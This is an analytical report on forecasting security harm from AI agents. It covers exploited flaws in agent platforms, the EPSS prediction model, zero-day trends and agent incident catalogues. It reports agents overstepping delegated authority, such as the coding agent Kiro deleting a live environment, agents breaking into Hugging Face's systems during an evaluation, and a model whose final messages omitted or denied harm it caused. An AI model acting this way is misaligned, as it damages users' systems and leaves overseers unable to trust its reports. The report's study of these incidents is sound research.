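That flaw, CVE-2026-33017, also lets an attacker run code without logging in. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it on its decoy servers within 20 hours of its disclosure on 17 March, and the first successful theft of data just under 25 hours after disclosure. Over 48 hours, Sysdig logged attempts from six internet addresses. Attempts from four of them arrived within minutes of each other and used identical code. Sysdig thinks these four were probably one operator, so there may have been only three attackers.

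This is strong evidence of how fast attackers move but weak evidence of harm, because the stolen data came from a decoy. Garrity describes similar attacks on VulnCheck's bait servers through two more Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. Intruders collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move on to other machines. Under the closest-cause rule, any loss from the use of such keys would count as credential abuse. When VulnCheck published its figures for the first half of 2026, CISA had not listed either flaw in its KEV catalogue, so a company that patched only listed flaws would have left both open.

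On these platforms, a known flaw can closely resemble a misconfiguration. CISA calls the 2025 flaw "Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability". A missing login check is a software flaw with a CVE number if the developer left it out, and a misconfiguration if an operator turned it off, but the attacker may not notice any difference. Google found 212 flaws disclosed in 2026 in software that runs AI models or passes requests to them, such as Ollama and LiteLLM. Nearly a quarter involved interfaces that require no login or servers that attackers can trick into making requests for them.

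Scans for exposed servers measure opportunities for attack. The count of more than 1,800 exposed OpenClaw installations doesn't show how many intruders reached them or what the agents behind them could access. Counts of exposed tool servers, the programs that give agents access to databases or mailboxes, have the same limit. A tool server that requires no password may be worth attacking if it can send mail from a company account, but hardly if it only offers weather forecasts.

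Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software were disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, including 782 in frameworks for building and coordinating agents. Google had confirmed exploitation of only a handful and had not yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. At the average rate of one exploited flaw in 431, three or four of the 1,500 would be exploited, so "a handful" is about what one would expect of ordinary software. VulnCheck, which counts more broadly, lists 28 exploited flaws in AI products for the first half of the year, nearly 6% of all the flaws it added in that period.

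These records suggest that known flaws and open servers are the main technical ways into self-hosted agents, with zero-days far less common. Zero-day attacks on agent servers may be missing from Google's records, since few defenders watch those servers as closely as they watch laptops. But an attacker who can get in through a newly published flaw has little reason to use a zero-day.

### Whether AI has raised the zero-day share

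AI systems became much better at finding software flaws in 2026, which could lead attackers to use more zero-days. Monthly CVE disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The best data on what attackers use come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) and from VulnCheck. The percentages in the Google rows and the monthly numbers in the VulnCheck rows below are calculated from their published totals and averages.

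| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google: zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Google: zero-days as a share of exploited flaws | 76% | 61% |
| VulnCheck: flaws exploited by the day of CVE publication, per month | 21 | 19 |
| VulnCheck: the same, as a share of exploited flaws | 29% | 23% |

The 2026 columns run to August for Google and to June for VulnCheck. The zero-day share fell in both sources. Google's count of zero-days rose, but its count of exploited known flaws rose much faster, from two or three a month to about seven.

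The two shares are so far apart because they measure different things. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes Google's 141 exploited flaws as ones that became public and came under attack within the same eight months. This inflates the zero-day share by excluding older flaws, which are never zero-days by the time attackers turn to them. VulnCheck counts a flaw of any age when evidence of exploitation first appears. It uses the CVE's publication date as the disclosure date, though Garrity says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the reality is more complex. If a vendor publishes a warning and a fix on Monday and the CVE record appears on Thursday, VulnCheck counts an attack on Tuesday as coming before disclosure, even though the flaw was already known.

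Google counted 22 zero-days in August, while the other seven months averaged nine or ten, hardly more than in 2025. August may be the start of an increase, but one month is too little to establish a trend, and VulnCheck's figures end before August.

AI discovery might not raise zero-days' share of attacks, because when defenders find a flaw, they report it, and it becomes a known flaw. For example, an AI research agent called Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731 in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven, so all of those attacks used a known flaw. Of 1,061 AI-found flaws that Garrity traced, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for flaws in general.

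Attackers can also lose zero-days they already hold when defenders discover the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 exploits from a private group. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before public disclosure, and outsiders independently discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile each year. If AI systems now find the same flaws for everyone who looks, that percentage should be much higher, and attackers should lose their stockpiled zero-days sooner.

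In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but were probably hindered by deployment mistakes that a competent group would not have made.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know when each flaw was first exploited, when it was fixed, and how many victims were attacked before and after the fix. They would also have to hold detection constant, since better monitoring finds more zero-days even if attackers use no more of them. One way to do that is to search old records for attacks on newly disclosed flaws, as Bilge and Dumitraş did. If AI is raising the zero-day share, such a search should find a growing proportion of victims attacked before the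 fix. For agents, the search would have to cover the servers that run them.

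## Predicting which software flaws will be exploited

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that the typical company fixes only about 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month, so it has to choose which to fix first. Many companies use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each day how likely it is that someone will try to exploit each published CVE in the next 30 days. A working group at FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, oversees EPSS, and the company Empirical Security maintains the model. The data behind EPSS also show how few published flaws attackers ever use, which helps in judging the long lists of flaws in agent software.

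### From a flaw to a probability

EPSS began as a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, studied 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Security sensors had recorded attempts to exploit 921 of them (3.7%) within a year of publication. The researchers used logistic regression, which adds up points for a flaw's features and converts the total into a probability. Their worked example is BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop:

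| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value for every flaw | −6.18 |
| Microsoft product | 2.44 |
| Ten references in the CVE record | 2.42 |
| Exploit built into an attack tool | 2.00 |
| Exploit code published | 1.50 |
| Lets an attacker run code | 0.57 |
| Works remotely | 0.23 |
| *Total* | 2.98 |

The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2.98), or about 95%. Without the two entries for exploit code, the total would be −0.52 and the probability 37%.

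Version 3, which the 2023 paper describes, works on a larger scale:

1. The system collects 1,477 variables for each flaw. They include phrases from its description, its vendor, age, type and severity, mentions on Twitter, and whether exploit code is public.
2. Sensors at four organisations record attempts to exploit known flaws. Some sensors guard real networks, and others are decoys, known as honeypots. From July 2016 to December 2022 they produced 6.4 million observations, each pairing a flaw with a day on which someone tried to exploit it.
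3. A learning program looks for patterns that link the variables to later attempts. It builds decision trees, which sort flaws through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can pick up combinations that a sum of points misses. Public exploit code might matter more, for instance, when anyone on the internet can reach the flaw.
4. Every day, the trained model turns the latest variables into a new probability for each flaw.
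5. The developers test the model on a period it was not trained on. For version 3, they calculated scores for 1 December 2022 and compared them with the attempts that sensors recorded over the next 30 days.

An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. EPSS therefore forecasts attacks, and a flaw can score close to 100% without anyone being harmed. Most of the sensors detect an attack by its signature, a known pattern in the traffic, so they miss attacks that nobody has written a signature for.

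### Coverage, efficiency and calibration

Suppose attackers will go after 50 of 1,000 flaws next month, and a company is choosing between three ways to decide what to fix.

| Rule | Flaws fixed | Attacked flaws among them | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 100 | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| Fix everything severe | 500 | 40 | 8% | 80% |
| Fix the highest predicted probabilities | 100 | 40 | 40% | 80% |

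Efficiency, or precision, is the share of fixed flaws that attackers targeted. Coverage, or recall, is the share of targeted flaws that the company fixed.

The real results for version 3 of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) followed the same pattern. The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In the December 2022 test, a company that fixed every flaw rated 7 or higher would have covered 82% of the attacked flaws by fixing 58% of all published ones. Fixing every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 8.8% would have achieved the same coverage by fixing 7% of published flaws.

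Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, attackers exploit about 10% of the flaws it scores at 10%. If the developers halved every score, the ranking would stay the same but the probabilities would be too low. A company could still use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first, but a forecaster would predict half as many exploited flaws, because the expected number is the sum of all the flaws' probabilities.

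Jacobs and colleagues found that version 3's predicted probabilities matched outcomes closely. They report a Brier score of 0.0162. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect. Because few flaws are attacked in any one month, even a forecast that treats every flaw the same gets a low score. Predicting 4.2% for every flaw, the share actually attacked that December, would have scored about 0.040.

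### How the versions compare

Efficiency and coverage depend on the cut-off a company chooses. To compare models independently of that choice, the developers plot efficiency against coverage at every possible cut-off and measure the area under the curve. A perfect model scores 1. A random ranking scores the share of all flaws that attackers went after, because a random selection contains, on average, that same share of attacked flaws. If the share is 2.5%, a random ranking has an efficiency of 2.5% at every level of coverage, so it scores 0.025.

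| Version | Introduced | December 2022 test | May 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 0.300 | |
| 2 | February 2022 | 0.429 | |
| 3 | 2023 | 0.779 | |
| 4 | March 2025 | | 0.514 |
| 5 | June 2026 | | 0.633 |
| *Random ranking* | | about 0.042 | about 0.025 |

Version 2 replaced the points formula with decision trees and shortened the forecast from a year to 30 days, to match companies' patching cycles. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* credits version 5's 23% gain over version 4 to better modelling, calibration and recognition of exploit code. Version 5 scored lower than version 3, but this doesn't show that EPSS got worse, because the tests used different months, flaws and sensor data. Attacked flaws also made up a smaller share of the list in 2026, which makes a high score harder to reach.

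The random scores in the 2026 test imply that about 8,000 flaws came under attack, or 2.5% of the 318,000 published by then. In December 2022, almost 8,000 of 192,000 published flaws came under attack. If the 2026 test also covered 30 days, the number under attack in a month hardly changed while the number of published flaws grew by two-thirds. The sensor network changed in between, so the match may be partly luck.

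### How many flaws attackers ever use

Sensors have detected attacks on about 6% of published vulnerabilities, according to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a 2024 study of 237,687 flaws. The share has been fairly stable. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* gives a 2026 count of more than 17,700 exploited flaws, or 5.6% of the 318,000 published.

Half of the exploited flaws never appeared at more than one in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten. Multiplying that 5% by the share of published flaws that are exploited shows that fewer than 0.3% of all published flaws ever spread that widely.

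Google's figure of one exploited flaw in 431 is far lower, but it covers only flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, and attackers may still exploit more of them. According to Cyentia Institute, half of the flaws that attackers eventually use are first attacked more than 139 days after publication. The 6% also includes failed attempts, whereas Google counts exploitation it has observed.

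Monthly scores alone are not enough to forecast a whole year. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) converts a 30-day probability p into a yearly one with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), which assumes that the score stays constant. A flaw with a 1% score would have an 11.5% chance of attack over the year. But applying the formula to the average share of flaws attacked in a month, 2.5%, gives 27%, more than four times the share ever exploited. The estimate is too high because attackers keep returning to the same flaws and leave most others untouched.

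### Whether the scores rise too late

Critics object that scores often rise only after attackers have started. *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026) describes a study by the security company Nucleus, which tracked the scores of 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to its KEV catalogue between October 2025 and March 2026. The median score movement was 121 times larger after listing than before, and all 22 scores jumped on the second day afterwards. Attackers were using eight of the flaws before CISA listed them.

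Part of this jump is probably built into the model. Version 3 uses KEV listing as an input, and if version 4 does too, a score should rise when CISA lists the flaw. The ratio of 121 also doesn't show how high the scores were before the listing, since a steadily high score would barely move in that period either. Netzer doesn't explain how Nucleus chose its 22 flaws, and Nucleus sells its own rating.

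Jay Jacobs, who helped create EPSS, answered a similar complaint in 2023 in Cyentia Institute's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* For the KEV, CISA's staff judge once whether anyone has exploited a flaw, while EPSS estimates whether sensors will detect attacks in the coming month. Just under 100 KEV flaws that had once shown exploitation activity showed none in September 2023. KEV flaws with low scores are also more likely to require local access or an existing account, or to lack public exploit code. This is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't help a company hit by a targeted attack that the sensors miss.

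Larger studies support some of the criticism. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, examined 1,226 KEV flaws and found that only 19.9% had ever scored 50% or more before listing, while 22.4% had no score. They checked one score a month, which misses quick rises, and 50% is a high cut-off. But SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) applied a cut-off of just 1% to the year's 245 KEV additions and found that it caught only about a third.

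There is often little time for a warning. Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) reports a median of nine days between a CVE's publication and its KEV listing for flaws published since 2022. In *Ties at the Top* (2026), Martinuz and Ceravolo allowed for this by scoring each flaw 30 days after publication and leaving out those that CISA had already listed. They then counted how many of the flaws added to KEV in the next 180 days were in each system's top 5%. For flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, the EPSS top 5% included 16 of 40 and the CVSS top 5% included 5. For those published in the first quarter of 2026, the counts were 3 of 11 for EPSS and 4 for CVSS, but breaking ties in the CVSS ranking differently could have reversed that order.

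CISA had listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by day 30 and listed another 40 later. EPSS is therefore more useful for sorting a backlog than for warning of attacks that begin within days. Anthropic advises security teams to fix the KEV flaws first and then use EPSS for the rest, which fits these results. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* quotes and endorses this advice. Late scores matter less for a forecast of yearly totals, which doesn't depend on identifying in advance which flaws will be exploited.

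### From disclosed flaws to harm in agent software

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) lists 24 CVEs that involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Of these, 21 had a severity of High or Critical, but if the general rate of 6% applies, attackers will only ever try to exploit one or two of the 24.

The exploitation rate for agent software could be higher than average. Eleven of the 24 flaws allow command injection or remote code execution, and in the 2019 EPSS data, flaws that let attackers run code were attacked about twice as often as flaws overall. But many tool servers have few users, which makes them less attractive to attackers.

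The choice of base rate matters a great deal. Suppose researchers disclose 1,000 flaws in agent platforms:

| | 6% ever attacked | One in 431 exploited soon after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number exploited | 60 | 2.3 |
| Chance that attackers use none | practically zero | about 10% |

The 10% figure assumes that whether one flaw is exploited is independent of whether others are. The 6% rate suits a question about exploitation attempts over many years, and Google's rate suits one about observed exploitation within months. The right rate for the next few years is probably between the two. As a rough check, VulnCheck's 28 exploited AI flaws from the first half of 2026 can be compared with Google's 1,500 disclosures over eight months, or about 1,100 over six. That gives a rate of about 25 per 1,000, though VulnCheck counts more broadly than Google.

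Even the number of exploited flaws is a poor guide to harm. If 57 of the 60 each affect one company and the other three each affect 200, those three account for 91% of the 657 victims. If AI tools then find another 1,000 flaws that nobody attacks, the disclosed total doubles and the harm stays the same. Attackers ignore most flaws because exploiting them would cost too much or earn too little.

The loss also depends on what each agent can do. Empirical Security acknowledges that EPSS is a global model, with no information about which systems a company runs or which matter most to it. EPSS gives a flaw in an agent platform the same score whether the agent books meeting rooms or pays suppliers.

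### What a score for prompt injection would need

EPSS depends on CVE numbers to connect a flaw's description, its exploit code and the records of attacks on it. Jacobs and colleagues left misconfigurations and flaws without CVE numbers out of the 2019 model because their data sources had no common way to identify them. Much of modern software still has this problem. Michael Roytman of Empirical Security told CSO that "there is no common enumerator" across cloud systems and applications.

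Prompt injection has the same problem. Some faults that let injected text through in a particular product have CVE numbers, but the technique itself has none. To score attacks on a medical assistant, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) had to use one CVE to stand for injection by the user and another for injection through outside content. A usable identifier would probably have to specify the agent product, the channel through which the text arrives and the action it triggers. "An email makes this assistant forward files" might work, but "Agents follow hostile text" is too broad because it applies to almost every agent.

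A forecasting system would also need sensors that detect attempted attacks. EPSS's sensors look for known patterns in traffic, but an attacker can word an injected instruction in countless ways, and the same sentence is harmless in an article about security. Only the logs of the agent's operator or model provider show whether it obeyed, and these logs often contain private mail and documents. Decoy agents with fake mailboxes could count attempts, as honeypots do for EPSS.

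A sensor that reliably detects injections might still not identify the weakness behind them. The 2019 researchers had this problem with common web flaws such as cross-site scripting, where one signature covers the whole class and rarely identifies a single flaw. Agents complicate this further, because an attacker can use an injection to exploit an ordinary flaw. He and colleagues describe a flaw in Anthropic's tool server for the code-management program Git that let an attacker run commands by controlling what the agent passed to the server, for example through injected text. A sensor on the server might record an attack on that CVE and miss the injection.

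The targets would also have to stay stable long enough to learn from. A given release of Langflow has the same flaws on every machine until someone updates it. An agent's response to hostile text depends on its model, instructions and tools, and partly on chance. A provider can replace the model without changing the agent's version number, so an attack's success in March may be poor evidence that it will work in April.

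These gaps leave little data for training a model. EPSS version 3 had records of attacks on 12,243 flaws, whereas the Agent Incident Registry has only 487 records, most of them disclosures or demonstrations. A cruder forecast could come sooner if providers published how many hostile instructions their agents encountered per million documents and how many the agents followed. Forecasters could then estimate injection incidents for whole groups of agents without predicting individual attacks.

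## What the catalogues of agent incidents count

Catalogues such as the Agent Incident Registry are the most direct evidence of how agents fail, but failures without an attacker make up 42% of the harmful cases in one catalogue and 86% in another. Much of that gap comes from the catalogues' different rules for what to include.

### How incidents get into a catalogue

To build the registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, court records, threat reports and the press. They found 602 candidates, or 487 after merging duplicates. Every record cites a source that the team could open and quotes a sentence from it. The registry covers events in which an AI system acted, was attacked, gave a person output to act on, or underwent a security test. It includes physical machines such as self-driving cars as well as language-model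 agents. A malware campaign counts as one record, however many victims it had.

Wang and colleagues built a catalogue called ROGUE-AI for their replication study. Their search agents found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents checked each report against the most detailed source they could open and confirmed 244, of which 76 needed a correction. One report that failed the check blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation had found human error. The researchers kept an incident only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm. This rule excludes failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and harm done by agents working for criminals, and it helped cut the catalogue to 199 incidents.

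*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 695 incidents drawn from two general databases of AI incidents. The team searched the databases for agent products and related words, then removed cases that involved no real agent, no actual failure or no interaction with people. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include ChatGPT, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot. In 65% of the incidents, a person took part at every step.

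They sorted failures by what went wrong between the person and the agent. In 261 incidents the agent overstepped what the user had delegated, and in 224 incidents users could not tell where information came from. An incident can fall under several headings, and the headings don't separate attacks from accidents, so we can't use this corpus to calculate shares for the seven failure classes. Even a careful search can miss many incidents. When the researchers sampled 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, a quarter of all those that belonged in the corpus.

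Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, collected 62 failures of agents that plan and act over several steps, 35 from the AI Incident Database and most of the others from companies' postmortems and researchers' disclosures. They assigned each failure to the earliest layer of control that could have stopped it. The layers start with the single agent and move up through groups of agents and human supervision to the operation of a whole fleet. They assigned 52 failures (84%) to the single-agent layer. As they acknowledge, the rule favors that layer, because a well-built agent could have prevented most failures, with or without an attacker. The 84% is therefore weak evidence about which kinds of failure are most common.

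### Demonstrated attacks and realized harm

ROGUE-AI includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products and 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild. Their causes barely overlap:

| Cause | Demonstrated by researchers | Harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 76 | 2 |
| Other attacks | 12 | 8 |
| No attacker | 1 | 62 |
| *Total* | 89 | 72 |

Prompt injection rarely appears in accident reports, but someone who read only security research would expect it to cause most of the harm.

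Part of the explanation is that researchers choose what to demonstrate. They are more likely to write a paper about stealing mail through a famous assistant than about an agent that deletes the wrong folder, which would be reported as a bug. Researchers also tend to warn the vendor before they publish, so the vendor may fix the weakness before criminals learn of it. But successful injections may also go unnoticed. Half of the demonstrated attacks (44) disclosed data, which a victim can miss far more easily than data loss, the most common harm in the wild (32 of 72).

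The registry shows the same divide. Harm occurred in 92 of its 110 in-the-wild records and 87 of its 92 failures without an adversary, compared with 2 of 199 responsible disclosures and 3 of 86 research demonstrations. This is partly true by definition, since researchers normally test attacks on their own accounts and harm nobody. One of the five exceptions was a demonstration that ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. Harm occurred in 38% of all the registry's records, but that figure mostly depends on how many disclosures and demonstrations the registry contains.

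Two other collections suggest that agents do a lot of damage during ordinary work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) identified 547 coding-agent failures in issues users filed on GitHub, and found that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data-security company Cyera, verified 344 damaging incidents, of which 188 had no outside attacker. Both studies draw on places where users complain about software, and people go there to report that an agent wiped their files much more often than to report a theft.

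### Why the registry and ROGUE-AI disagree

Kumar and colleagues base much of their analysis on 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Harm occurred in 81 of these, and 34 of those 81 were failures without an adversary. The table compares this share with others calculated from the published counts.

| Set of incidents | Harmful cases | Without an attacker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry, all records | 184 | 87 | 47% |
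| Registry, the AI system acted | 124 | 77 | 62% |
| Registry, a generative AI system acted | 81 | 34 | 42% |
| Halamish and Tokarev | 344 | 188 | 55% |
| ROGUE-AI | 72 | 62 | 86% |

Even within the registry, the share of failures without an adversary depends on which records are counted. Leaving out 44 records about self-driving cars and other physical machines lowers it from 62% to 42%, because none of those failures involved an adversary.

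Different dates explain some of the disagreement between the registry and ROGUE-AI. The registry covers 2022 to early September 2026, while ROGUE-AI covers 2025 into October 2026. Incidents without an attacker became much more common in 2026, so the registry should contain a smaller share of them. But to reach 86%, it would need more than 250 further harmful failures without an attacker and no further attacks. Part of the increase in 2026 may also only reflect companies publishing more of their test failures, since about 27 of ROGUE-AI's 90 incidents without an attacker come from AI companies' own evaluations.

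The difference in scope probably matters more. The two shares would match if the registry dropped about 41 of its other 47 harmful cases, and ROGUE-AI's rules would exclude many of them. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, defines "in the wild" as an observed attack, misuse or campaign, so the category includes cases where criminals used agents as tools, which ROGUE-AI leaves out. The registry also counts a system's automatic fetch of a web resource as an agent's action, whereas ROGUE-AI requires a decision by the agent.

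The two catalogues also treat malicious components differently. The registry counts hostile packages and ordinary software flaws as causes in their own right. ROGUE-AI counts a hostile package only if the agent did something with it that caused the harm. If a developer installs a backdoored package by hand and it steals the company's keys, the case doesn't qualify, because the agent made no decision. At most eight of ROGUE-AI's 72 harmful incidents can therefore involve a malicious component. ROGUE-AI also lists ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately, though the registry would probably count them as in the wild. Adding them to the 72 would lower the share of incidents without an attacker to 76%.

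Neither figure can be used directly in the forecast. ROGUE-AI leaves out most break-ins through open servers, stolen keys and software flaws, which make up four of the seven failure classes, so its 86% share for agent error is too high. The registry's 81 cases include criminal misuse, which the forecast excludes. They also omit 29 harmful cases in which the AI system was the target, many of which the forecast would count. To get a usable share, someone would have to recode the individual records under the seven classes.

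### Which incidents become public

Halamish and Tokarev counted 65 deletions and 22 exposures of data or secrets, but they think exposures and access-control failures are heavily under-reported. A user whose family photos disappear knows at once and may post about it the same day, while a company whose agent forwarded a contract to a stranger may never find out, or may prefer to keep quiet if it does.

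Verizon's breach data have the opposite bias, because they record leaks and miss almost every accidental deletion. Using both kinds of source helps show what each one misses, but not how many thefts go undetected. If prompt injections were as common in reality as failures without an attacker, an injection would have to be 31 times less likely to enter the ROGUE-AI catalogue. That is a big difference, but it is possible for an attack designed to leave no trace.

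The totals also depend on a few prolific publishers. Enkrypt AI warns readers that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The ten largest publishers supply about half of the registry's 336 main records, and excluding them raises the proportion with realized harm from 24% to 40%. One of the ten, the security blog Embrace the Red, supplies 75 records, none of which involved realized harm.

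The same problem affects comparisons between AI companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models, 18 from METR's own tests, 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large number probably reflects how much it publishes. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, after agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR called on companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

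Malicious actors are the largest category of risk in MIT's classification of the AI Incident Database. This doesn't conflict with ROGUE-AI, because the database covers every kind of AI, including tools that people use to deceive or defraud others.

### When coders disagree

Two people who read the same report may blame different causes. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

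κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

ROGUE-AI shows why the correction for chance matters. An AI model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the original labels, which other models had assigned. The new and original labels agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases, or 91.7%. But most of the incidents had no attacker, so two coders guessing in those proportions would agree about 74% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.917 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or 0.68, which is good but not excellent. The main result would hold even if all six disagreements were attacks originally mislabelled as accidents, since 56 of the 72 incidents would still have had no attacker. The finer causes are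 less certain, since the labels matched in only 55 cases.

Kappa also depends on how independent the coders are. Telukunta and colleagues got 0.83 when they gave one model two differently worded prompts, but only 0.64 when they used a second company's model. Settling the new disagreements added 13 incidents, one of which they later removed, so changing the coder made the catalogue about a quarter larger. The Carnegie Mellon team used human coders and reports kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 for its failure types. Kumar and colleagues report no kappa because their second reviewer could see the first one's labels. They mark 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent acted at all. They also disclose, as a conflict of interest, that their employer sells security products for agents.

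Some disputes are about an incident's cause. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated part of a live environment while fixing a problem, and a cloud service in parts of mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Wang, Zhu and colleagues code this as an agent with overextended authority, because Kiro had inherited an engineer's permissions and bypassed a required two-person sign-off. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue* describes an engineer who let the agent work without the required peer approval and with broader permissions than expected. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls". Under the forecast's closest-cause rule, this is agent error if the agent decided to delete the environment, but someone who accepts Amazon's explanation would call it misconfiguration.

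A single outage hardly affects the totals, but ROGUE-AI contains many similar cases. It puts 21 of the 72 harmful incidents under "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent did roughly what its user asked but took a drastic step that a human process would have held for approval. Someone who blames the missing approval step could classify all 21 as misconfigurations. Assuming none of the 21 involved an attacker, agent error would then fall from 62 cases (86%) to 41 (57%), but it would still be the largest class.

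More detailed records would settle some of these disputes. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases usually lack the agent's logs and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Without these records, someone classifying the incident often can't tell whether the agent misread its instructions, never received them or followed a stranger's. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, since in the ROGUE-AI replications one model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

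### Why company surveys give no base rate

Surveys seem to fill a gap in the catalogues because they also cover companies with no incidents to report. In a survey by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 65% of 418 IT and security professionals reported at least one agent incident in the past year. The alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), released five days earlier, puts the figure at 47% of 445 respondents. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that 88.4% of organisations had an agent-related breach.

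A forecaster can't turn any of these percentages into a rate per agent. Suppose a company runs n agents and each has the same independent chance p of an incident in a year. The chance of at least one incident is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A result of 65% implies that each agent has about a 10% chance of an incident if every company runs 10 agents, but only about 0.1% if every company runs 1,000. Many companies couldn't give an accurate count of their agents, since 82% of the survey's respondents had discovered agents they didn't know they had.

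The surveys also leave the meaning of "incident" largely to the respondent. One person may count an agent that opened a file outside its task, while another counts only a theft that cost money. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference between 47% and 65% is not evidence of growth. Zenity, an agent security vendor, paid for the survey with the 47% figure and helped write its questions. Token Security, another such vendor, did the same for the survey with the 65% figure. Both companies benefit from a high number, though this doesn't make the answers false.

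The survey results may show what the catalogues miss. Data exposure came first in the Token Security survey, where 61% reported it, 43% reported operational disruption and 35% reported financial losses. In the public catalogues, deletion dominates. This difference fits the suspicion that companies keep leaks to themselves, although "data exposure" may include many cases in which no outsider saw anything.

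### What reporting laws will add

Some reporting is becoming compulsory. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

These laws concern far more severe events than most of those in the catalogues. California's definition covers deaths or injuries that follow when someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. Replit's deleted database would not qualify. The duty to report also falls on the model's developer, while the company that deploys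 an agent is often the only one that knows what the agent destroyed. The state will publish summaries without names, which will help count extreme events but won't let outsiders recode the cases.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for a "serious incident". The term covers serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models and of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk must report such incidents. An agent that drafts invoices or edits code would often fall outside the high-risk group, and a lost folder would rarely be serious enough to count.

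European reports could still help find causes. Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for reports on the chain of events and a root cause analysis, though the EU had not yet explained how to do that analysis. Such reports could settle disputes like the one over Kiro if investigators get the logs and regulators publish enough detail. They would not supply a base rate, because none of these laws makes companies report how many agents they run or how many tasks those agents finish without harm.

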